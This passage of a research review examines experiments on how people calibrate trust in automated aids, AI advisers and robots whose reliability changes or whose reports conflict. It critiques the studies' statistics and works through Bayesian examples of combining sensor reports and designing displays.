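In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) used the same pictures and the same two sequences of reliability as the earlier experiments, but they also showed participants the correct answer after every trial, which the earlier experiments had not done. They recruited 80 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They expected trust to follow reliability.

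The researchers detected no change in trust or self-confidence from block to block in either group. Participants who had started with the perfect aid trusted it more throughout. Participants' accuracy again rose and fell with the aid's reliability, more strongly in that group, as it would if its members followed the aid more often.

Both groups saw 225 right recommendations and 75 wrong ones. An observer who counted every trial equally would therefore estimate the aid's accuracy at 75% in either group. An observer who counted only the latest block would estimate 100% for the aid that had improved and 50% for the one that had declined. Participants instead reported more trust in the aid that had declined, even though it was now guessing. First impressions seem to have lasted for 300 trials, despite the correct answers.

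The statistics make this less certain. The test for the difference between groups has 452 degrees of freedom, too many for 80 people, so the analysis probably treated each person's six block averages as if they came from different people. If each person's ratings hardly changed between blocks, the published F value of 28.1 would be about six times too large, and a value of 4.7 would only narrowly pass the usual 5% test (p = 0.03). This kind of analysis also counts differences between people as noise, which makes changes within a person harder to detect. The finding that trust stayed flat is therefore weaker than it looks.

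Holland and Neyedli suggest that feedback steadied trust, because trust had fallen in an experiment without it. But *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), an earlier study from the same laboratory, used the same pictures and reliability sequences without feedback, and trust stayed flat there too, with no difference between the groups. Both experiments with flat trust recruited people on Mechanical Turk and showed the picture before the advice, whereas the experiment with falling trust used mostly students and showed the advice first. Either difference could explain the conflicting results. To isolate the effect of feedback, a single experiment would need to give it to a random half of the participants.

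### Switching can follow reliability without any learning

Unlike the other colour experiments, the 2024 experiment without feedback used the judge–advisor sequence, so the researchers could measure reliance directly as the share of disagreements in which people switched answers. They excluded people whose first answers were right less than 56.7% of the time, which left 80 of the 139 recruited.

The switching rate rose by about two percentage points per block with the improving aid and fell by about three with the worsening one. Neither trend was statistically significant alone, but the difference between them was. Holland and colleagues conclude that people's reliance on a machine can rise and fall with its reliability while their trust in it stays the same.

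Their measure would change this way even if nobody learned anything about the aid. A guessing aid contradicts right and wrong first answers equally often, while a perfect one contradicts only wrong answers, which people give up more readily because they are less sure of them. The students in the drone simulation abandoned about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones after a disagreement. If 70% of first answers are right, people who always switch at those rates will switch in about 59% of disagreements with a guessing aid and 72% with a perfect one. That rise of 13 points over five steps is nearly three points per block, about what the experiment found.

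A fairer test would compare switching separately for trials where the first answer was wrong and trials where it was right. If people had learned that the aid was improving, they would switch more often in both sets.

### When feedback does teach people

Other research finds that feedback matters a great deal. In four experiments on repeated conversations with an AI adviser, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people adjusted to the quality of the advice only when they received explicit feedback on their answers. Without it, an adviser that had been wrong on every earlier trial was as persuasive as one that had always been right. In an exploratory analysis, *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that people with feedback generally gave more weight to an AI's predictions over time, but gave them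 less weight just after the AI's advice had pulled a good first estimate away from the truth. People without feedback showed neither pattern.

It is much easier to tell an adviser that is always right from one that is always wrong than to detect a 10-point drop in reliability. Suppose an observer sees every correct answer and knows that a machine is either still 90% reliable or has dropped to 80%. Each success divides the odds of a drop by 1.125 (0.9 / 0.8), and each failure doubles them (0.2 / 0.1). If the machine's reliability has dropped, an observer who starts from even odds needs about 66 trials on average to be 95% sure of it, whereas the blocks in the colour experiments lasted 50 trials.

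A fall from perfect accuracy is much easier to detect than a rise to it. A machine that drops from 100% to 90% will make an error within about ten trials on average, and one error proves that it is no longer perfect. Establishing an improvement from 90% to 100% with 95% certainty takes 28 successes in a row. People may therefore be slow to notice that a machine has improved because they have seen too few trials, not because they hold its earlier errors against it. This doesn't explain why some participants missed the full change from 50% to 100%, which would have been obvious from the last block alone to anyone who was counting.

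People may also be poor at the counting. In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024), people in virtual reality watched a robot whose reliability changed, and they did not behave as one would expect from the probabilities of the outcomes.

### Learning that an adviser has changed

Psychologists study such changes with a standard method called reversal learning. A cue that has predicted a reward begins to predict the opposite, and the researchers measure how quickly people adapt. In some studies, the cue is a human adviser whose helpfulness changes during the session.

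To keep up with changes in an adviser's reliability, a learner has to give old outcomes less weight. One simple way is to move the estimate of reliability a tenth of the way towards 100% each time the advice is right, and a tenth of the way towards 0% each time it is wrong. Suppose an adviser is right in 36 of the first 40 trials and then in only 8 of the next 20. Someone who counts every trial equally will estimate the adviser's reliability at 44 out of 60, or 73%. Someone who uses the simple rule will typically arrive at about 46%, much closer to the 40% that now applies.

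This speed is a disadvantage when nothing has changed. If an adviser stays at 90% accuracy, the tenth rule's estimate keeps varying by about 7 points either way, while the simple count settles near 90%. A good learner would therefore forget quickly when advisers tend to change and slowly when they don't.

The hierarchical Gaussian filter, a model that researchers fit to people's choices in these experiments, does this by estimating two hidden quantities at once. *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility* sets out the equations. Let x₂ be the adviser's current tendency to help and x₃ the volatility, meaning how changeable that tendency is. Then

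chance that the advice is right = 1 / (1 + e^(−x₂))

variance of the change in x₂ from one trial to the next = e^(κx₃ + ω)

where κ and ω are constants that differ from person to person. An x₂ of 2.2 corresponds to advice that is right 90% of the time. If the variance is 0.02, a typical change before the next trial leaves that figure between 89% and 91%. If the variance is 0.4, the range is 83% to 94%. A learner who thinks the adviser is that changeable has less reason to hold on to the old estimate and should give the latest outcome more weight.

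*Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning* compared 12 models of how people learned from an adviser. Based on the model that clearly fitted best, it concluded that people estimate both how accurate the advice is and how changeable the adviser's intentions are.

Whether people do the same with a robot is unclear, because a failing sensor, unlike a human adviser, can't decide to mislead. In the original task, according to *Neural Dynamics of Social Cognition*, the researchers compared advisers who chose their cards deliberately with advisers who picked them blindfolded, and the hierarchical model was needed to explain learning from the deliberate ones. A robot with a dirty lens is more like the blindfolded adviser. If people expect changes of mind only from other people, they may be slower to revise their opinion of a machine. That would fit the flat trust ratings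 in the colour experiments, but nobody has tested it by comparing a human adviser and a robot under the same reversal.

### Advice that worsens for a while

An aid's accuracy can also drop and then recover. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, simulated this with 131 people, some of them students at Paderborn University in Germany and the rest online. Participants sorted either geometric shapes into two types by rules they had to learn, or pictures into real photographs and AI-generated fakes. They did this first alone and then, in a second session, with advice they believed came from an AI.

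The advice was right about 90% of the time in the first three blocks of 24 trials. Its accuracy then fell to 75%, 60% and 45% in the next three, and returned to 90% for the last three. Before starting, one group heard that the AI was very good but sometimes made errors, and that they should make use of it. The other group heard the same, but was also warned to stay cautious. This second group was told that human intuition was a useful guide to the AI's errors, and that they should decide for themselves when to rely on it.

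The table converts the published sensitivity scores to accuracy, assuming that participants favoured neither answer.

| Phase | Advice right | Accuracy, neutral instruction | Accuracy, sceptical instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decline | 90% | 84% | 84% |
| During the decline | 75%, then 60%, then 45% | 74% | 76% |
| After the recovery | 90% | 84% | 84% |

Participants had been right about 68% of the time when working alone. They did better with the advice even during the decline, when the advice was right only 60% of the time on average, although the extra practice may also have helped.

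The sceptical instruction made almost no difference. People who heard it accepted 44.2% of the wrong advice, against 46.0% in the other group, but they also accepted slightly less of the right advice (85.1% against 85.9%). Because four in five recommendations were right, the loss on good advice outweighed the gain on bad advice by about a fifth of a percentage point. Taken at face value, these rates mean that the instruction would help only if the AI were right less than about 71% of the time. Both groups had heard that the AI could make errors, so the experiment compared a mild warning with a stronger one. Peters and Scharlau note that a single warning at the start resembles the disclaimers on chatbots, and cite another study in which a disclaimer that stayed visible throughout reduced over-reliance.

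The change in trust is harder to establish because the paper contradicts itself. According to the abstract, trust rose and distrust fell after the advice got worse, but the results and conclusion report the opposite. The published coefficients at the end of the decline are positive for trust and negative for distrust, which would normally support the abstract. But a rise in trust after so many errors would be strange, and the text discusses a fall at length. The fitted average for trust is also below 2 on a scale from 1 to 7, although people accepted 77% of the advice, so the analysis may have miscoded the ratings. Plotting the averages from the public data could resolve this. Until then, the study is good evidence about accuracy but poor evidence about whether trust rose or fell.

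Peters and Scharlau also found that the first drop, from 90% to 75%, had no clear effect on the ratings. They suggest that distrust requires longer exposure to errors or more frequent errors. Participants gave the relevant rating after 24 trials at 75%. Even an ideal observer who saw every correct answer would need about 32 trials to be 95% sure of that drop, and participants did not see the correct answers when they had the AI's advice.

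### One false alarm at the start or the end

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, varied when an AI made its only error. They showed 364 people 14 images with the AI's classification of each. Half played a military operator looking for security risks, and the others moderated social media for content harmful to children. For some participants, the AI made no errors. For the rest, it made one false alarm, flagging something harmless as dangerous, at the first image, the last image or a random point between. The false alarm was either severe or minor, as another 117 people had judged beforehand. Participants rated their trust once, after the last image, on a scale from 1 to 5.

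Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe false alarm came last, and 3.35 when a minor one did. The differences were clear only in the military setting, where a severe false alarm at the end lowered trust by 0.85 points compared with no error. In the social media setting, the drop was 0.55 points and not statistically significant. One participant explained that the mistake "could have ended lives", which suggests why a false alarm, usually the less serious error for a guard, can be the more serious one when a soldier might respond with a weapon.

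Freel and colleagues attribute the result to recency bias, the tendency to give too much weight to recent events. The evidence is stronger for an effect of severity than for one of timing. Averaged over both settings, trust was 3.11 after an early error and 3.01 after a late one, a small difference. In the military setting, the significant comparisons were between the late severe error and either minor errors or no error. None of them compared it with the same severe error at the start, which would isolate the effect of timing. When the groups that saw no errors were excluded, the effect of timing was still significant, but barely (p = 0.047), and its interaction with severity no longer was (p = 0.08).

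Weighting the last error more heavily can be reasonable if the AI's reliability may have changed, because an error on the last image could be the first sign of a fault. If its reliability is fixed, one error in 14 means the same wherever it falls. Under the tenth rule, a person who starts with an estimate of 90% would end at about 95% if the error came on the first image and 88% if it came on the last.

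These results seem to conflict with those of Holland and Neyedli, whose participants kept their first impression through a long decline, but differences in how trust was measured could explain this. Freel and colleagues' participants gave a single rating, seconds after a conspicuous mistake, in a session of 14 images. Participants in the colour experiment gave 30 ratings over 300 trials, in which errors were frequent, harmless and hard to see without the feedback. People who have marked the same scale many times may also repeat their previous mark out of habit.

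### When the feedback itself is false

In all these experiments, any feedback that people received was true. A guard may have only an incident log to go on, and logs contain mistakes. Suppose that a share f of the outcomes in the log is inverted, at random, and that the robot's reliability is r. The robot looks right in two kinds of case. It was right and the log is correct, or it was wrong and the log is inverted:

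apparent reliability = r(1 − f) + (1 − r)f

Suppose a robot is right in 80 of 100 reports, and a quarter of the outcomes are inverted in the log. The log then lists 60 of the 80 correct reports and 5 of the 20 wrong ones as correct, so the robot looks 65% reliable.

| Share of outcomes inverted | 60% reliable robot looks | 80% reliable robot looks | 95% reliable robot looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 80% | 95% |
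| 10% | 58% | 74% | 86% |
| 25% | 55% | 65% | 72.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 100% | 40% | 20% | 5% |

The agreement formula also applies here, with the log in place of the person. If a quarter of the log's outcomes are inverted, the log is right 75% of the time, and the guard is counting how often the robot agrees with it. The measured gap between good and bad robots is multiplied by 1 − 2f, where f is the fraction of outcomes inverted. With an accurate log, a guard needs about 40 reports from each robot before the gap between one that is right 80% of the time and one that is right 60% of the time is twice its standard error, compared with about 190 when a quarter of the outcomes are inverted.

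If fewer than half of the outcomes are inverted, the better robot still looks better. A guard who also takes their own accuracy from the log will see both figures move towards 50%, but the higher one will stay higher, so the decision to switch is unaffected. The guard can choose wrongly when only one of the figures depends on the log. A guard who knows from long experience that they are right 70% of the time should give way to an 80% robot when they disagree. If the log inverts a quarter of the outcomes, the robot will look 65% reliable, and the guard will overrule it and be right 10 percentage points less often. A guard who knows the inverted fraction, f, can recover the robot's true reliability by calculating (apparent reliability − f) / (1 − 2f), which here gives (0.65 − 0.25) / 0.5, or 80%.

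Errors in real logs may not be random. The earlier robot, whose threat reports were right only half the time because threats were rare, raised 90 true alarms and 90 false ones in 1,000 places. If 30 of the 90 intruders leave before the guard arrives, the guard will log 60 correct alarms out of 180, and the robot's threat reports will look 33% reliable instead of 50%. Errors can also make a machine look more accurate than it is, as happens if strike records count everyone killed as a combatant.

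No published experiment appears to have inverted the outcome feedback about a threat-judging robot or any other machine adviser, or to have reversed which of two threat-judging robots was right. The reversal experiments with human advisers come close, but in those the adviser changed and the feedback stayed true.

The nearest experiment with a machine reversed a different signal, the AI's stated confidence. In one condition of *Learning to Trust* (2026), the AI was less accurate when it reported higher confidence. The researchers fitted a model with one parameter for a person's general trust in the AI and another for their response to its stated confidence. Over the trials, the second parameter fell from 0.59 to −1.2, so people learned to treat high confidence as a warning. General trust hardly changed, going from 0.60 to 0.45. In another condition, where the AI was merely overconfident,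 general trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9. People can evidently learn that a signal means the opposite of what it seems to without losing much general trust in the machine, although some participants learned this better than others.

The same skill would do harm if the feedback were inverted. A guard with a fully inverted log would see an 80% reliable robot appear to fail four times in five. The guard might learn to do the opposite of what the robot recommended, and would then be right 20% of the time while the log marked every mistake as correct.

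A guard can tell whether the robot or the log is wrong if they record their own judgement before hearing the robot's, because a false log can't change how often the two agree. A guard who is right 72% of the time will agree in about 63% of cases with a robot that is right 80% of the time and makes its errors independently, but in only 37% if the robot's accuracy has dropped to 20%. If the log starts to show the robot failing while the rate of agreement stays near 63%, about 20 more reports are usually enough for the guard to be 95% sure that the log is wrong.

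## When two machine sources contradict each other

A guard may have two machine sources, such as a robot and an incident log, or a thermal camera and a motion detector. When they contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and the guard usually has to act before finding out which.

### Combining two reports

Suppose a 90% reliable sensor reports a threat and a 70% reliable sensor reports none. Under Bayes' rule, the better sensor's report multiplies the odds of a threat by 0.9 / 0.1, or 9, and the weaker sensor's report multiplies them by 0.3 / 0.7, or 3/7. Together they multiply the odds by about 3.9. If threats are as common as safe places, the chance of a threat is about 79%.

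If one place in ten holds a threat, the odds of a threat start at 1 to 9. The better sensor's report of a threat raises them to even, and the weaker sensor's report that the place is safe then lowers them to 3 to 7, a chance of 30%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Among 1,000 places, the sensors give this combination of reports at 27 of the 100 that hold threats and at 63 of the 900 that are safe, so 27 of those 90 places hold a threat.

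The multiplication assumes that the sensors make their errors independently. That assumption fails when two cameras mistake the same hot pipe for a person. The table shows the results for 100 cases as the sensors share more of their errors, with threats and safe places equally common.

| | Independent errors | Some shared errors | Weaker sensor repeats every error of the better one |
|---|---|---|---|
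| Both right | 63 | 66 | 70 |
| Only the better sensor right | 27 | 24 | 20 |
| Only the weaker sensor right | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Better sensor right when they disagree | 79% | 86% | 100% |
| Both right when they agree | 95% | 92% | 88% |

Shared errors therefore make a contradiction less of a reason to doubt the better sensor, and make agreement less reassuring. In the last column, agreement is slightly weaker evidence than the better sensor's report alone, because the other sensor repeats every error the better one makes.

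Sources can also share data. If a robot's software has already used the weaker sensor's reading to calculate a 90% chance of a threat, the correct estimate is still 90%. A guard who lowers it to 79% because of that sensor has counted the reading twice.

### Four responses to a contradiction

When two sensors disagree, a guard could follow the better one, average the two, side with whichever matches their own view, or ignore both. If there are only two possible answers, the last three all lead the guard to keep their own judgement. Averaging treats the sensors as equals, so their reports cancel out. One sensor always matches the guard's view, so siding with it doesn't change their decision.

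A guard who is right 75% of the time on their own would be right 90% of the time by following the better sensor. Accepting the sensors' answer when they agree and keeping their own when the sensors disagree would make the guard right 88.5% of the time. The difference is so small that an experimenter can't tell from decisions alone which strategy a guard used. But the strategies leave guards with different beliefs about the machines, which affects how much they use the machines next time.

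### Distrust that spreads from one machine to another

A person who distrusts both machines after one has failed may be treating them as a single system. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) tested whether people judge each automated aid on its own record (component-specific trust) or let one aid's failures lower their trust in the other (system-wide trust). In the study, 36 people flew a simulated drone while monitoring two gauges, each with its own aid, and the aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one overall estimate of reliability.

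*What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes the later work. In their journal article, Keller and Rice used aids that were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, and again found that an unreliable aid reduced trust in a reliable one. Rice and Geels increased the number of gauges to four, three of them with perfect aids, and removed the flying task, but participants still judged the aids as a group. More information and feedback improved participants' performance but did not stop them from doing this. A third experiment, with eight gauges, found that distrust spread more after false alarms than after misses.

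The aids in these experiments watched different gauges, so they never contradicted each other. Pooling would matter if they did, because someone who treats the 90% and 70% sensors as equally reliable will let their reports cancel. If 10% of cases are threats, and the 90% sensor reports a threat while the 70% sensor reports none, that person will put the chance of a threat at 10% when it is really 30%.

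A person who finds one device faulty can reasonably trust others somewhat less. Suppose a maintenance crew is equally likely to be good, leaving 1% of devices faulty, or poor, leaving 5% faulty. Finding one faulty device makes it 83% likely that the crew is poor, and raises the chance that the next device is faulty from 3% to 4.3%. But this reasoning applies mainly to devices the person knows nothing about. Keller and Rice's participants had used both aids, and that experience should soon have outweighed any general suspicion.

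Rice and colleagues' own two studies concern devices with no track record. They asked 94 people to imagine a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, or the same flight without the fault, and to rate their trust in the masks, autopilot, flaps, landing gear and seat video. Another 120 people imagined a rental car whose low-fuel light came on with the tank almost full, or a car without the fault. In both studies, the fault lowered trust in unrelated devices. However, the published tests pool the faulty device with the other four, so they don't show how much of the drop came from the others.

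Of the many personal characteristics Rice and colleagues measured, only negative feelings about failing automation predicted the loss of trust. Those feelings are nearly the same thing as lost trust, and participants reported them after reading about the fault. Lopez et al. (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, still consider it unresolved whether people distinguish between the parts of a system.

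### A second opinion on a film review

In the first experiment of *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), 428 people decided whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. They saw verdicts from an AI that was right about 15 of the reviews, and three of the four groups also saw a second opinion on the same reviews from another online worker. The researchers had picked workers who agreed with the AI on 77%, 50% or 30% of the reviews, depending on the group.

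Participants saw the two verdicts but not how accurate either source was. The researchers published how often participants agreed with the AI when it was right and when it was wrong, which is enough to calculate the participants' accuracy. The last column comes from the researchers' regression model and describes a typical participant.

| Worker agreed with the AI on | Worker right | AI right when they disagreed | Participant followed the AI when they disagreed |
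|---|---|---|---|
| 77% of reviews | 72% | 57% | about 62% |
| 50% of reviews | 52% | 73% | about 69% |
| 30% of reviews | 42% | 74% | about 67% |

The workers in the bottom row did worse than chance, so their contradictions gave little reason to doubt the AI. Yet participants followed the AI almost as rarely there as in the top row. Without a second opinion, they followed it on about 87% of the reviews it got right and 79% of those it got wrong. They seem to have doubted the AI when it was contradicted, no matter who contradicted it, which is closer to distrusting the machine than to weighing two sources.

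With the second opinion, participants in the 77% group followed the AI's wrong verdicts about 12 percentage points less often, but also rejected its right verdicts about 6 points more often. Because the AI was right three times in four, accuracy fell by about 1.6 points overall, a change too small for the experiment to detect. At these rates, the second opinion would have raised accuracy only if the AI had been right less than about two thirds of the time.

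A second experiment, with 516 people, described the second opinion as coming either from another worker or from another AI model. Both versions used the workers' judgements, and the label had no detectable effect on how much people relied on the main AI. This is the closest of the three experiments to a conflict between two machines, but a real second AI might disagree with the main one on different reviews than the workers did. Lu and colleagues also found that accuracy was lower in two of the four groups with a second opinion than in the group without one. That finding is less certain because their main tests count each person's 20 decisions as if 20 people had made them.

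In the third experiment, 336 people judged reviews, and those in two of the three groups could request a second opinion. Only 31 people in one group and 44 in the other did. The 31 could consult workers who usually agreed with the AI. They followed the AI's wrong verdicts less often than similar people who had no such option (47% against 61%), without rejecting significantly more of its right ones. Lu and colleagues suggest that people ask when they suspect an error. The evidence for this is weak, because these 31 requested second opinions on 51% of the reviews the AI got wrong and 47% of those it got right. People who ask for a second opinion may also be more doubtful to begin with, and matching them on age, education and similar traits would not remove that difference.

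### When a panel of AIs splits

In the main study of *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 260 people in Japan each judged 50 profiles, predicting a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone wanted a second date. After giving a first answer, they saw the verdicts and reasons of one, three or five AIs, each right 70% of the time.

In two of the three tasks, accuracy was slightly higher with three AIs than with one (73.7% versus 70.6% for income), and five brought no further gain. When a person's first answer differed from the majority's, their response depended heavily on whether the three AIs were unanimous.

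| Task | Switched to a unanimous panel | Switched to a 2–1 majority | Kept a right answer against a wrong unanimous panel | Kept a right answer against a wrong 2–1 majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

A single dissenting AI made people much more likely to keep their own answer, whether it was right or wrong. An ideal observer would also trust a split panel less. If three AIs are each 70% reliable and make independent errors, their unanimous verdict is 93% likely to be right, but a 2–1 verdict is only 70% likely to be right, the same as a single AI's, because two opposing votes cancel. Participants were right about 64% of the time on their own, so they had little to gain by switching to a split panel's answer. The gain may have been even smaller, because the AIs had learned from the same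 500 cases and their errors were probably not independent.

The researchers didn't randomly assign which profiles the AIs disagreed on. The profiles that divided the AIs are probably harder for people too, so some of the difference between the columns may come from the difficulty of the profiles rather than the disagreement.

With five AIs, participants became more accurate after a 4–1 split but not after a 3–2 split. One participant wrote that the AIs' disagreement "confused me", while others described counting votes. Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that wide disagreement undermines sensible use of the advice. They may be right, but a 3–2 split gives participants very little evidence to use.

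### Contradictions inside one system

A single machine can also produce contradictory reports. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. An AI model judged each car three times, once from the photographs, once from the specifications and once from both. Half the participants saw only the overall verdict, and the others saw all three. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the photograph and specification verdicts agreed.

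| | Overall verdict only | All three verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice, verdicts agreed | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Rejected wrong advice, verdicts agreed | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Followed right advice, verdicts disagreed | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Rejected wrong advice, verdicts disagreed | 46.2% | 46.7% |

People followed the AI more when they saw the verdicts agree, even when it was wrong, but seeing them disagree changed almost nothing. Participants had some reason to be impressed by agreement, since two independent judges who are each right 70% of the time are right in 84% of the cases where they agree. They couldn't know that these verdicts came from one model, or that the researchers had removed any link between agreement and accuracy. But having taken agreement as a reason for more confidence, they should have taken disagreement as a reason for less. Perhaps the extra detail made the AI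 look more thorough and offset the doubt.

Mishra and colleagues suggest other reasons. Participants may not have known what a disagreement meant, and the explanations some of them read described each verdict separately, without saying why the two differed. Participants also never learned the correct prices, so they could not find out whether disagreement was a warning sign.

### A robot against a person's memory

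When a household robot contradicts a person's memory, the person has no second machine to consult, but the robot's own records can serve as one. In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 people a video, filmed from a user's viewpoint, of a robot that managed a family's health. The robot announced at 4 PM that it was time for the user's medicine, but the user remembered it as due at 5 PM.

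The video had four versions. In the transparent versions, the robot answered the user's question with details from its records, including an edit made through the family's shared account. In the others, it only repeated the time. The researchers also made the robot either businesslike or sociable, with greetings, gestures and recollections of earlier conversations.

Overall, 113 people chose the robot's time and 53 the remembered one. The other ten chose something else. Transparency clearly changed how people explained the contradiction:

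| Most likely cause, according to participants | Opaque robot | Transparent robot | Took the medicine at the robot's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own mistake | 50% | 22% | 87% |
| Somebody else changed the schedule | 5% | 35% | 34% |
| A fault in the robot | 20% | 19% | 46% |

The last column covers everyone who gave that explanation, whichever robot they saw. People who blamed another person tended to reject the robot's time, and transparency made that explanation much more common, so one would expect fewer people to follow the transparent robot. Fewer did (59%, against 69% for the opaque one), but the difference was not statistically significant. Its standard error is about seven points in groups this size, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. About 12 points more people followed the sociable robot than the non-sociable one, but this difference was not significant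 either. Neither feature had a detectable effect on rated trust.

Wang and colleagues interpret the preference for the robot's time as a tendency towards overtrust, especially among participants who followed the robot despite suspecting a fault or interference. But the researchers never established which time was right, and people often misremember schedules. Participants also watched a video and imagined being the user, so the memory they rejected was not their own. People may hold more firmly to their own memory, or be more careful with a real pill.

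### Ways of displaying the disagreement

A designer can show a guard the disagreement, show each source's record, or merge the sources into one report. None of these researchers tested two threat detectors that contradicted each other, so the evidence for choosing among these displays comes from work on film reviews and car prices, and from calculation.

Simply showing the disagreement has the weakest support. In the car experiment, showing separate verdicts had no effect when they conflicted and made errors harder to catch when they agreed. In the film experiments, it made people doubt good and bad advice alike. That might suit a task in which following a wrong report is the worst outcome, as Lu and colleagues suggest. Mishra and colleagues propose showing separate verdicts only when they conflict and stating what the conflict means for reliability. But people would soon learn that no conflict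 on the display means agreement, and agreement misled the car buyers. Agreement that people infer may persuade them less than agreement they see, but this would need testing.

Showing the guard each source's record provides information that Lu and colleagues' participants lacked. In Lu and Yin's earlier experiment, telling people a model's accuracy made them rely on it accordingly. But pooling persisted in the four-gauge experiment, which suggests that information alone won't always keep people from merging two records. The usual records also leave out shared errors. A more useful record would cover only past conflicts and show how often the threat was real when each sensor was the only one to report it. If one place in ten holds a threat, a threat is 30% likely when only the 90% sensor reports one, and about 3% likely when only the 70% sensor does. Such a record needs no assumption about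 independence, but building it takes hundreds of reports with known outcomes.

Merging the two reports spares the guard the arithmetic, and Tsuchiya and Baba cite evidence that simple averaging or voting usually beats people's own choices among advisers. But a merged report that gives only a verdict can leave out information the guard needs. If threats and safe places are equally common, the best verdict is always the 90% sensor's, so the other sensor never changes it. If threats are rare, the best verdict in every conflict is "safe", even though there is a 30% chance of an intruder when the better sensor reports one and the other does not. A guard should search such a place if a miss is more than about 2.3 times as harmful as a false alarm.

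A merged probability keeps that information. If threats and non-threats were equally common, it would display 79% when the better sensor reports a threat and the weaker one doesn't, and 95% when both do. A guard who is always 85% likely to be right would keep their own answer when the sensors conflict and accept the sensors' answer when they agree. If all three make independent errors, the guard would be right in about 92% of cases, compared with 90% for obeying the better sensor. The designer has to estimate the base rate and the sensors' shared errors correctly, and tell the guard that the number already accounts for how rare threats are.

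The guard may still ignore the merged probability. Car buyers who saw only a merged verdict were right 62% of the time, but would have been right 75% of the time if they had followed it. The guard may also know something the software doesn't, such as that a cat in the warehouse sets off the motion detector. The case for a merged probability is therefore strongest if the guard can still see the separate reports on request.
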